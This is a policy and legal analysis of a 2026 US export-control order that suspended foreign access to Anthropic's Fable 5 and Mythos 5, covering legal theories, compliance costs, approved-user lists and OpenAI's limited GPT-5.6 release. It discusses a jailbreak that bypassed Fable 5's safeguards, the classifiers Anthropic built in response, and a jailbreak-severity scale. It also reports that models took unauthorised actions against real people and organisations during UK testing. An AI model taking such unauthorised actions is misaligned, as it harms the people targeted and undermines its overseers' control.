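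Harvard Law Review responds by again drawing a comparison to object code. Recovering source code from a finished program is possible but laborious, and BIS does not treat that possibility as a release. It would be odd to treat possible distillation differently. Commerce might reply that distillation is a more practical threat, but that would justify only a much smaller order. Distillation takes a massive number of questions, so a rule against it would target accounts that ask unusually many and would not need to restrict foreign users who ask only a few.

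Rozenshtein's theory concerns the model's answers. It avoids the problem of release because the provider plainly reveals an answer to the person who asked for it. An answer may count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something that the EAR cover, such as software for cyberattacks. Suppose a French customer asks Fable 5 for a poem, then for a summary of a published paper on network security, and then for original technical help in building a controlled hacking tool. The poem is not technology. The summary would normally fall outside the EAR because the information is already public. If the model gives the technical help, Anthropic may well have exported controlled technology to France.

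Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* supports this view, but says that answers can be controlled technology only "in some cases" and must be judged transaction by transaction. It also applies the idea to employees. When a laboratory tests an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, a successful test could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. The laboratory can't always know beforehand whether an answer will fall under the EAR or under the separate rules for military technology.

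This is the most persuasive argument for some control over hosted access, because it relies on what the user actually receives. But it is hard to use in defence of Lutnick's order, which restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or the items they might help someone build. As the Harvard Law Review points out, a user has at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written.

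To justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filter could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Rozenshtein describes this as a preventive justification, and it depends on facts that the two sides disputed. The ban was far too broad if the filter let through only a few minor findings. If the filter could fail badly, the government had a better reason to stop access while Anthropic repaired it, but still needed a legal provision that allowed it to do so.

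Commerce's position would also be hard to limit to Anthropic. Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading, any company with an AI-driven cloud product might need licences for foreign customers and for foreign staff who maintain its systems. Security tools that look for software flaws would be the most obvious candidates. Most online software would probably not need a licence, because BIS does not require one for exporting most programs to most destinations. But providers would still have to classify everything their foreign users could reach, which was unnecessary under the 2014 opinion. On Mayer Brown's narrower reading, BIS meant only to address the models' offensive abilities, not to assert authority over AI models in general.

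### What else Commerce could have done

The most conventional option was to add advanced models to the Commerce Control List through a published rule. Everyone would then have known which models were covered, and competitors with similarly capable models would have faced the same requirement. The list still contained 4E091, the disowned entry for model weights, but that entry had never restricted hosted access, so reviving it would not have stopped the customer in Paris from using a hosted model.

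A new permanent entry takes time to write, so BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it urgently needs to control before it has settled on a classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 once it has identified the technical features that make a model worrying, so that all developers know what concerns the government. This would have addressed the complaint that Commerce singled out Anthropic, but BIS would have had to describe those features first, and it may not have had time to do so before the order went out.

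Neither kind of listing settles the question about prompts. A classification determines whether an exporter needs a licence, but a provider that exports nothing doesn't need one, even for the most tightly controlled item.

Sanctions law suits services better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the president to restrict transactions and dealings in property as well as exports. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most sanctions, already forbids some cloud-based services to Russia. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, discussing the 2014 opinion, noted that a cloud company that exports no software might still be exporting a service under the sanctions rules.

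According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is nonetheless an even weaker basis than the EAR. OFAC has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and the existing emergency order on information technology concerns foreign adversaries and is designed for imports. The Berman Amendment also bars the president from using IEEPA powers against "informational materials" such as books and films, a category that arguably includes a model's answers.

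Harvard Law Review treats that exemption as a limit that the EAR lack, which is true of the regulations in general but not of section 4817, the power that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(4) bars the Secretary from using that subsection to control any technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), the section of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. The exemption would not necessarily have defeated the order, because the amendment has its own exceptions and a court might decide that a model able to write hacking tools is not informational material. But Commerce would have had to answer the argument under either law.

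### Legion LegalTech v. United States

An Anthropic customer, rather than Anthropic itself, took the argument to court. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to building and running its platform. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and raised the exemption for informational materials.

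Legion would have had to show that the government caused its loss. Its American staff lost Fable 5 because Anthropic disabled the model for everyone, which the letter did not strictly require. The government could have argued that Legion's complaint was therefore with Anthropic. Legion could have answered that Anthropic had no other choice, because it had only a few hours' notice and no way to check nationality. Legion had a stronger case for its employees in Canada, since the order applied to them directly.

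The judge never had to decide, because Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Legion dropped the suit after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

Commerce still held to its theory on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that selected organisations could have Mythos 5 again. He said the company no longer needed a licence to export the model to them, "including deemed exports and reexports" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

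## Why Anthropic disabled the models for everyone

Anthropic complied with the order in under five hours, which was too little time to settle whether a prompt counts as an export. Even on a broad reading of the letter, Anthropic could have kept serving American citizens inside the United States. It cut them off too because it could not distinguish them from other users in that time.

### Friday afternoon, 12 June

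Senior officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw its new model altogether. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met that morning and then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to a person close to the company, they first asked for him around noon and he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. Over three calls, he argued that the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was narrow, but he did not persuade them.

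Accounts differ on what the reported 90-minute deadline was for. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That deadline would have passed at 2:30, almost three hours before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also puts the deadline before the letter. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter, which would have meant a deadline of 6:51 p.m. The letter gave no grace period, and the models stayed up well past 6:51, so the earlier deadline seems more likely.

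Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. Officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*), while a source familiar with Anthropic said it had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic had several hours that day to consider withdrawing the model, but the published accounts of the calls do not mention any request to sort users by nationality.

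Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It might have avoided a blanket suspension if it had been given a few months to build a nationality check, or if it had already had one.

### What went offline

Anthropic had taken down both models by 10 p.m. It removed Fable 5 from its chatbot, its programming tools and the interface other companies use to send requests. The State of AI, a news site, reports that paying companies and free users lost access at the same moment, that sessions in progress failed, and that new requests went to a weaker model.

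Anthropic also had to stop access through the cloud companies that resell its models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had been offering Fable 5 on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, from data centres in Northern Virginia and Stockholm (AWS, 2026). In a status notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for "all users in all regions" (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). Turning off Stockholm alone would have achieved little, because a customer in Berlin could send requests to Virginia. Fable 5 also went offline on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

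Lutnick had named only two models, and every other Claude model stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which already handled the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Customers could therefore switch to those models, and Anthropic kept at least part of their business.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's own staff lost access. The company could have identified which of them were foreign nationals, because American employers must check that new employees may work in the country. But a spokesperson declined to comment on whether foreign-born staff would lose access, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

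### Why a rule about foreigners reached Americans

To block only the accounts an order covers, a provider must know which ones they are, and Anthropic could not tell from location which of its users in the United States were foreign. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that the rule on foreigners inside the country made compliance "completely impossible". That was true of selective compliance that evening, but Anthropic could still comply by disabling the models for everyone.

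Much of the traffic also came from people with no Anthropic account. Suppose an American company sells accounting software with an assistant that runs on Fable 5. When a bookkeeper types a question, the company's server sends it to Anthropic under the company's account. Anthropic knows which company sent the request, but not whether the bookkeeper is an American or a Canadian working in Ohio, and the software company may not know either.

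Nationality rules are even harder to apply to automated systems. An agent might review a program written by engineers in Austin and Toronto, then send its findings to both. No one typed the prompt, so it isn't obvious whose nationality counts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may have to control indirect use, including by systems that automatically send requests to a restricted model, as well as direct log-ins. Even a perfect check of Anthropic's own account holders would have missed these indirect users.

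### Penalties and an unclear order

Lutnick warned that any penalties would be "prompt", Reuters reported. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation (as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a $20 subscription, the fixed amount would apply. The maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation, and individuals can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

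A company can be civilly liable for a violation it did not intend, although criminal liability requires wilfulness. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld civil penalties without proof of knowledge under the predecessor of today's statute. A provider could therefore be liable for serving a foreigner who had convincingly lied about being American. BIS considers intent and compliance efforts when it sets a fine, so a company that had screened its users carefully would probably pay far less than the maximum. But Anthropic had no settled guidance on what counted as careful screening for a chatbot.

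Anthropic also did not know how BIS would count violations. If one foreign user sent 200 prompts in a week, BIS could count that as one unlicensed export, one for each day of use, or 200. The counting method matters far more to a company answering millions of prompts a day than to one shipping ten machines a year.

The letter's wording added to the uncertainty. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly*, called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". On that reading, Anthropic could have kept both models available to all customers and stopped only transfers of the technology itself.

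If Anthropic had relied on the narrow reading and lost in court, it would have had to defend every answer it had given a foreigner since 5:21. If it had read the letter broadly and been wrong, it would have lost some revenue and annoyed its customers, and BIS was unlikely to punish it for serving too few people. A cautious company in this position will usually choose the broad reading, even if its lawyers think the narrow one is better. The calls had also removed much of the practical doubt about what officials wanted. Officials had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to take the model down, so telling them that evening that their letter did not apply to chatbots would have been risky.

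### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of Anthropic's business. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 70 percent of them foreign, and a nationality check that catches 99 percent of the foreigners:

100,000,000 × 0.70 × 0.01 = 700,000

The provider would still be serving 700,000 foreign users without a licence. If each user counted as one violation, the maximum civil penalty would be about $262 billion, more than a quarter of the $965 billion at which investors had recently valued Anthropic. The check would also wrongly reject some Americans. If it rejected 5 percent of them, 1.5 million would lose access.

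BIS would be very unlikely to seek $262 billion. If it instead fined the provider the maximum amount for one in every thousand foreigners the check misses, the fines would total 700 × $374,474, or about $262 million.

Suppose each American user brings in 50 cents a day more with the new model than with the older one that stays available. Shutting down the new model for all 30 million American users would then lose $15 million a day, or $270 million over 18 days, roughly as long as the outage lasted. Screening and shutting down would therefore cost about the same, since foreign revenue is lost either way. The table changes one assumption at a time.

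| Assumption changed | Foreign users missed | Expected fines | American revenue kept by screening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | $262 million | $270 million | About even |
| Average fine is a tenth as large | 700,000 | $26 million | $270 million | Screen |
| Check catches 99.9% | 70,000 | $26 million | $270 million | Screen |
| Check catches 95% | 3,500,000 | $1.3 billion | $270 million | Shut down |
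| Order lasts 3 days | 700,000 | $262 million | $45 million | Shut down |
| Order lasts 90 days | 700,000 | $262 million | $1.35 billion | Screen |
| Check takes 14 days to build | 700,000 | $262 million | $60 million | Shut down |

The last case assumes that the provider shuts down while it builds the check, so screening can earn it money on only four days of an 18-day order. A provider that stays open without a check does much worse, because it screens out none of the 70 million foreigners and its expected fines rise to $26 billion. Of these cases, this is the closest to Anthropic's position on the Friday evening.

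Screening users beats disabling the models under a long order only because the calculation counts one violation per user. If BIS counted each day of use separately, the fines would grow as fast as the revenue, and the provider would do better to keep the models disabled for everyone, however long the order lasted.

The calculation also leaves out some factors that push a provider towards a shutdown. An executive can't weigh a possible prison sentence against subscription revenue. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, does not want to explain an export investigation to investors. Customers who built their work around the model also bear much of the loss from a shutdown, and if they neither leave nor sue, that loss hardly affects the provider's decision.

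### Could Anthropic have done less?

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the "net effect" of the order was that the company "must abruptly disable" both models for all customers. The claim that it had to do so is convincing for the general public using Fable 5 on 12 June, but less convincing for some smaller groups and for the weeks that followed.

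Anthropic could have tried to keep serving US government customers, since agencies know who works for them and often hire only citizens, but it had little government business left. In February, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

Anthropic could also have kept serving firms that were willing to certify that only US citizens, permanent residents and protected persons would use the models. An employer has records that a website lacks, and a 20-person company could probably have answered the same night. A bank with 50,000 employees would have needed much longer, and would then have had to shut out some of its staff. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes that global firms might have to decide by citizenship rather than role which lawyers may use which tools. If a firm's certificate had been false, Anthropic might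 still have faced civil liability, though the certificate would have been good evidence that Anthropic had not broken the rules on purpose.

For Mythos 5, this option was more realistic, because Anthropic was already offering the model only to selected organisations. Herrera and Nolan cite a source close to the company who said that, some weeks earlier, it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos at the government's request. Anthropic could therefore have kept a few American organisations connected if they had promised to exclude their foreign staff. This would still have been difficult, because participants such as Amazon and Microsoft employ many foreigners, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the model whose safeguards had first alarmed officials. When selected organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, Lutnick's permission covered their foreign employees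 too, so staff did not have to be sorted by nationality.

A short delay would have been the riskiest choice. Anthropic could have asked for the weekend to build a check or get the letter clarified, but without an answer from Commerce, it would have been serving millions of foreigners after receiving written notice not to. It would have been safer to shut down first, then reopen to Americans in stages as they proved their status. Dean Ball, a former White House official, told users to expect "to have to prove your citizenship to use Anthropic models".

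Anthropic did not reopen Fable 5 that way. The lack of a real-time check explains why it shut everyone out on 12 June, but not why every American was still shut out two weeks later, when it might have had time to check at least some of them. A plausible reason is that it kept expecting the order to end. It called the order a misunderstanding on the first night, and on 18 June its head of international business said he was "very confident" the models would return within days. Few companies would build a system to collect passports from tens of millions of people because of an order that might end in a few days. If Anthropic had known the order would last 18 days, it might have decided differently.

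Anthropic could also have applied for a licence, as it was invited to do in the letter. This would not have helped that night, because the government's timetable gives agencies up to 90 days to decide an application, and BIS would have started from a presumption of denial. But an application could have proceeded while the models were down, and it might have forced Commerce to say which users worried it. There is no public sign that Anthropic filed one. Instead, it sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate an end to the whole requirement, which took less than 90 days.

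### Did the shutdown put pressure on the government?

If the ban had affected only foreigners, few of the people it hurt could have voted in American elections. By cutting off Americans as well, Anthropic gave domestic companies a reason to complain to the Commerce Department, whether or not it intended to. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, who called the restriction "so domestically impactful that it will lead to massive internal pushback".

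Cybersecurity executives at large American companies then asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and an American customer sued. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a filter against the reported bypass and promised closer cooperation. It is hard to say how much the loss of American access contributed to that decision, because the executives had also objected to the order's reasoning.

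No public evidence shows that Anthropic intended the shutdown as pressure. The company was losing money on its newest product, apologised to customers and left its other models running, although withdrawing those too would have caused far more disruption. It had also done what officials asked on the phone, which David Sacks said was to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. The fix took about two weeks, so on the Friday evening Anthropic could only withdraw the model.

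Anthropic may still have seen the political advantage, since a company can choose the legally safe course and also be glad to embarrass its opponent. Internal messages comparing a partial shutdown with a total one could show whether it did, but none have become public.

### The comparison with banks

Banks have responded similarly to financial sanctions and money-laundering rules. A bank that handles a forbidden payment can face a large penalty. In 2014, BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. A small charity or money-transfer business earns a bank little by comparison, and checking where its money goes is expensive. So some banks stop serving all such customers, a practice known as de-risking.

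In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer businesses. A London court temporarily blocked it from closing the account of one of them, Dahabshiil, an important channel for money sent to Somalia. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. Most of these customers had broken no law. Like Anthropic, the banks would be penalized for serving a prohibited customer, while much of the harm from turning away legitimate customers fell on others.

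Banks usually know much more about their customers, though, because the law requires banks to identify them. Banks drop a group of customers because further checks cost more than the business is worth. Anthropic had no legal duty to identify its customers and no records of who they were, so it faced a practical barrier before cost was an issue. R Street rejects the comparison with bank identity checks because the law requiring them does not apply to AI companies.

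The forbidden group also makes up a different share of customers in the two cases. Sanctions lists cover a tiny share of a typical bank's customers, so a bank that closes 250 accounts to avoid one bad payment is turning away mostly lawful business. The June order covered all foreigners, who were perhaps a majority of Fable 5's users. Anthropic's restriction may therefore have been less excessive than many banks', because a smaller share of the people it excluded were outside the rule, even though it shut out the company's entire home market.

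A bank also can't stop serving everyone for 18 days, whereas Anthropic could withdraw two products and keep the rest of its business. The sellers of Nvidia chips who reportedly refuse to supply any data centre with Chinese customers are acting more like the banks. They are refusing one group of buyers to avoid checking them, and they have not said when they would resume sales.

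## Approved-user lists and the return of access

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a new model that only a short list of organisations could use, and officials were involved in drawing up both lists. The idea came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the ban on Anthropic's foreign users.

### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

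In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer gives officials the model 30 days before the partner release and then limits access to partners for three weeks, the public would get the model 51 days after officials first saw it. An earlier outline had allowed the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

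Trump said early access was meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. He did not define a trusted partner or say whether a foreign company or government could be one.

The section on the framework ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. A White House official later described the order as barring mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and the order separately preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law against Anthropic, so the disclaimer probably did not restrict him.

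The law firm HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers to stay out of the nominally voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a different concern, that the government will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

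### A list for Mythos 5

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, who had met him and other senior officials in the days before. Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He found that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations named in Annex A of the letter, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees.

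This list avoided most of the identification problem that had led Anthropic to shut everyone out. The company only had to match accounts to named organisations, which already knew who worked for them. If Annex A included an American bank, for example, the bank's Canadian security analyst in Toronto could use Mythos 5 without anyone having to check her nationality. But the letter covered employees, so on its wording Anthropic still needed a licence to serve a foreign contractor working beside her, unless his own firm was also on the list.

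The list also determined which Americans could use the model. The 12 June order had never required a licence for an American company with only American staff in the United States, so such a company did not legally have to be in Annex A. But Anthropic announced that it could redeploy Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", and restored access only for users the government had approved. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, so some of them probably had to wait. The names in Annex A do not appear to be public.

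Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if officials were relying on user vetting for Mythos 5 and on safeguards for Fable 5. They could vet 100 organisations but not the general public, so they had to be satisfied with Fable 5's safeguards before it could return.

### New safeguards for Fable 5

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Subscribers on most plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits.

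The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique described in the Amazon researchers' report and says it blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases. As before, blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had already made its classifiers cautious so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. The new classifier wrongly flags even more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Even a small increase can affect many people. If one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and the classifier blocks one more in every 200 harmless requests, it turns away about 50 more harmless requests for each attempt at misuse.

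This may not have improved security much. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. A user whose request Fable 5 blocks may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's safeguards block the request too.

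Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the department needed to block every foreigner from using the model. But strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing, and outsiders cannot judge how serious this one was without CAISI's own findings.

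Anthropic's account of the return does not mention any check on nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what the company had done to address the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. The company may have been preparing a check, but there is no sign that access depended on one. The foreigners whom Lutnick had excluded on 12 June regained access on 1 July to a model with a stricter filter.

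This outcome fits the official concern about the bypass better than the reported fear that a China-linked group would distil Mythos. A classifier that blocks hacking requests does little to stop someone from collecting thousands of ordinary answers to train another model.

### Anthropic's commitments

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's withdrawal letter said that Anthropic had also promised to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity.

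Anthropic says it will give designated officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers on them. When it finds significant misuse or a serious jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), it will notify officials and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also show them its threat reports before publication, and it promised dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research.

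Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane calls this a "conditional reprieve" because Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are not public, so a customer deciding whether to rely on Fable 5 cannot tell what would count as a breach.

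Anthropic has proposed one way to make such decisions more predictable. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would have given both sides something more definite to argue about on 12 June. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge, so the government would need to check the scores itself.

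### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted its next model without a binding order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber and science policy offices had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

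OpenAI complied the next day. Quartz (2026) puts the number of partners at 20, with Amazon's Bedrock platform as one way to reach the model. Everyone else had to wait, including nearly all of OpenAI's American customers. The company did not have to sort anyone by nationality, because access depended on whether an organisation was on the list.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that the company only told officials their names. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". A White House official later denied this, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

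All three accounts could be accurate. OpenAI had the legal right to add a customer against the government's wishes, but the timing was bad because Fable 5 was still offline and Commerce had just shown that it could impose a licence requirement in an afternoon.

OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a gradual release. In its tests, Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI judged the model to be below its own "critical" threshold for cyber risk, but cited the limits of such tests as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. It objected to the government's process, which it said kept the best tools from cyberdefenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limit as a short-term step and wanted a "repeatable process" for later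 models.

The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI did further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. It began to widen the preview worldwide before the launch, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI released Sol and two cheaper versions on schedule.

### The unpublished framework

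The White House finished its framework by its early August deadline and went over it with selected companies on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. While the government reviews a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

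The framework excludes open models because a list of approved users is useless for a model that anyone can download. But as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, this also excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, which developers of open models have no way to obtain.

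The White House had not published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. This makes it hard to tell whether later models have gone through the same process as GPT-5.6. Developers take part voluntarily, and there appears to be no public list of the models officials have reviewed or the partners they have helped to choose.

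Since then, the administration's more visible work has concerned how developers run their own companies. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 9 October, the president's new AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents. On 3 December, its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the September commitments, which are not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that control standards and board reviews are due in January.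 None of these deadlines concerns who gets a new model first.

### Foreign partners and allied governments

The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. Four days later, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad. It has not published a list of when each partner regained access. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

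Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did get access to both companies' models. Nolan reports that it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. Its version of GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore less restricted than the public one. During the tests, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

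The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before launch. It had dropped that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the request nor its withdrawal seems to have involved a published rule, and there is no comparable public information about other allies. A Japanese or French testing agency may have to ask each developer for access, and the developer may then have to ask Washington.

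### Speed and favouritism

The main advantage of handling access this way is speed. The government and the companies settled the Anthropic dispute in 18 days and the GPT-5.6 restriction in 13, while an ordinary export licence application can take 90. Officials can also fit each list to the danger a model poses. If a model is good at finding software flaws, it is sensible to let the companies that maintain important software use it for two weeks before attackers can.

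The same freedom lets officials favour some companies over others. The law firm Fenwick points out that nobody has defined the criteria for trusted partners, and that the selection process could matter as much as the models if early access becomes a commercial advantage. If two American security firms had been bidding for the same contract to inspect a bank's software, and only one was among OpenAI's 20 partners, its competitor would have been without GPT-5.6 for the 13 days that the partner could use it. The competitor would have had no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to, and might never have learned whether officials had considered it.

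Amazon's position shows how access decisions can look improper even if everyone behaves properly. Its researchers reported the bypass that led to the ban on Anthropic's Fable 5, and two weeks later its platform was one of the routes to a restricted OpenAI model. Amazon also lost sales of Fable 5, and there is no evidence that officials rewarded it. But without stated criteria or reasons, officials cannot easily show that they didn't.

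Both supporters and sceptics of regulation have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach (both quoted by Nolan).

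Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its test of hacking ability, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could see which abilities worried officials. If it named every partner, thieves might learn where to look for access to a restricted model. The government could still publish the criteria for becoming a partner, a time limit for its decisions and a way to challenge them.

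### Bills to replace individual letters

None of the three main proposals in Congress for a more formal system had become law by early December. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

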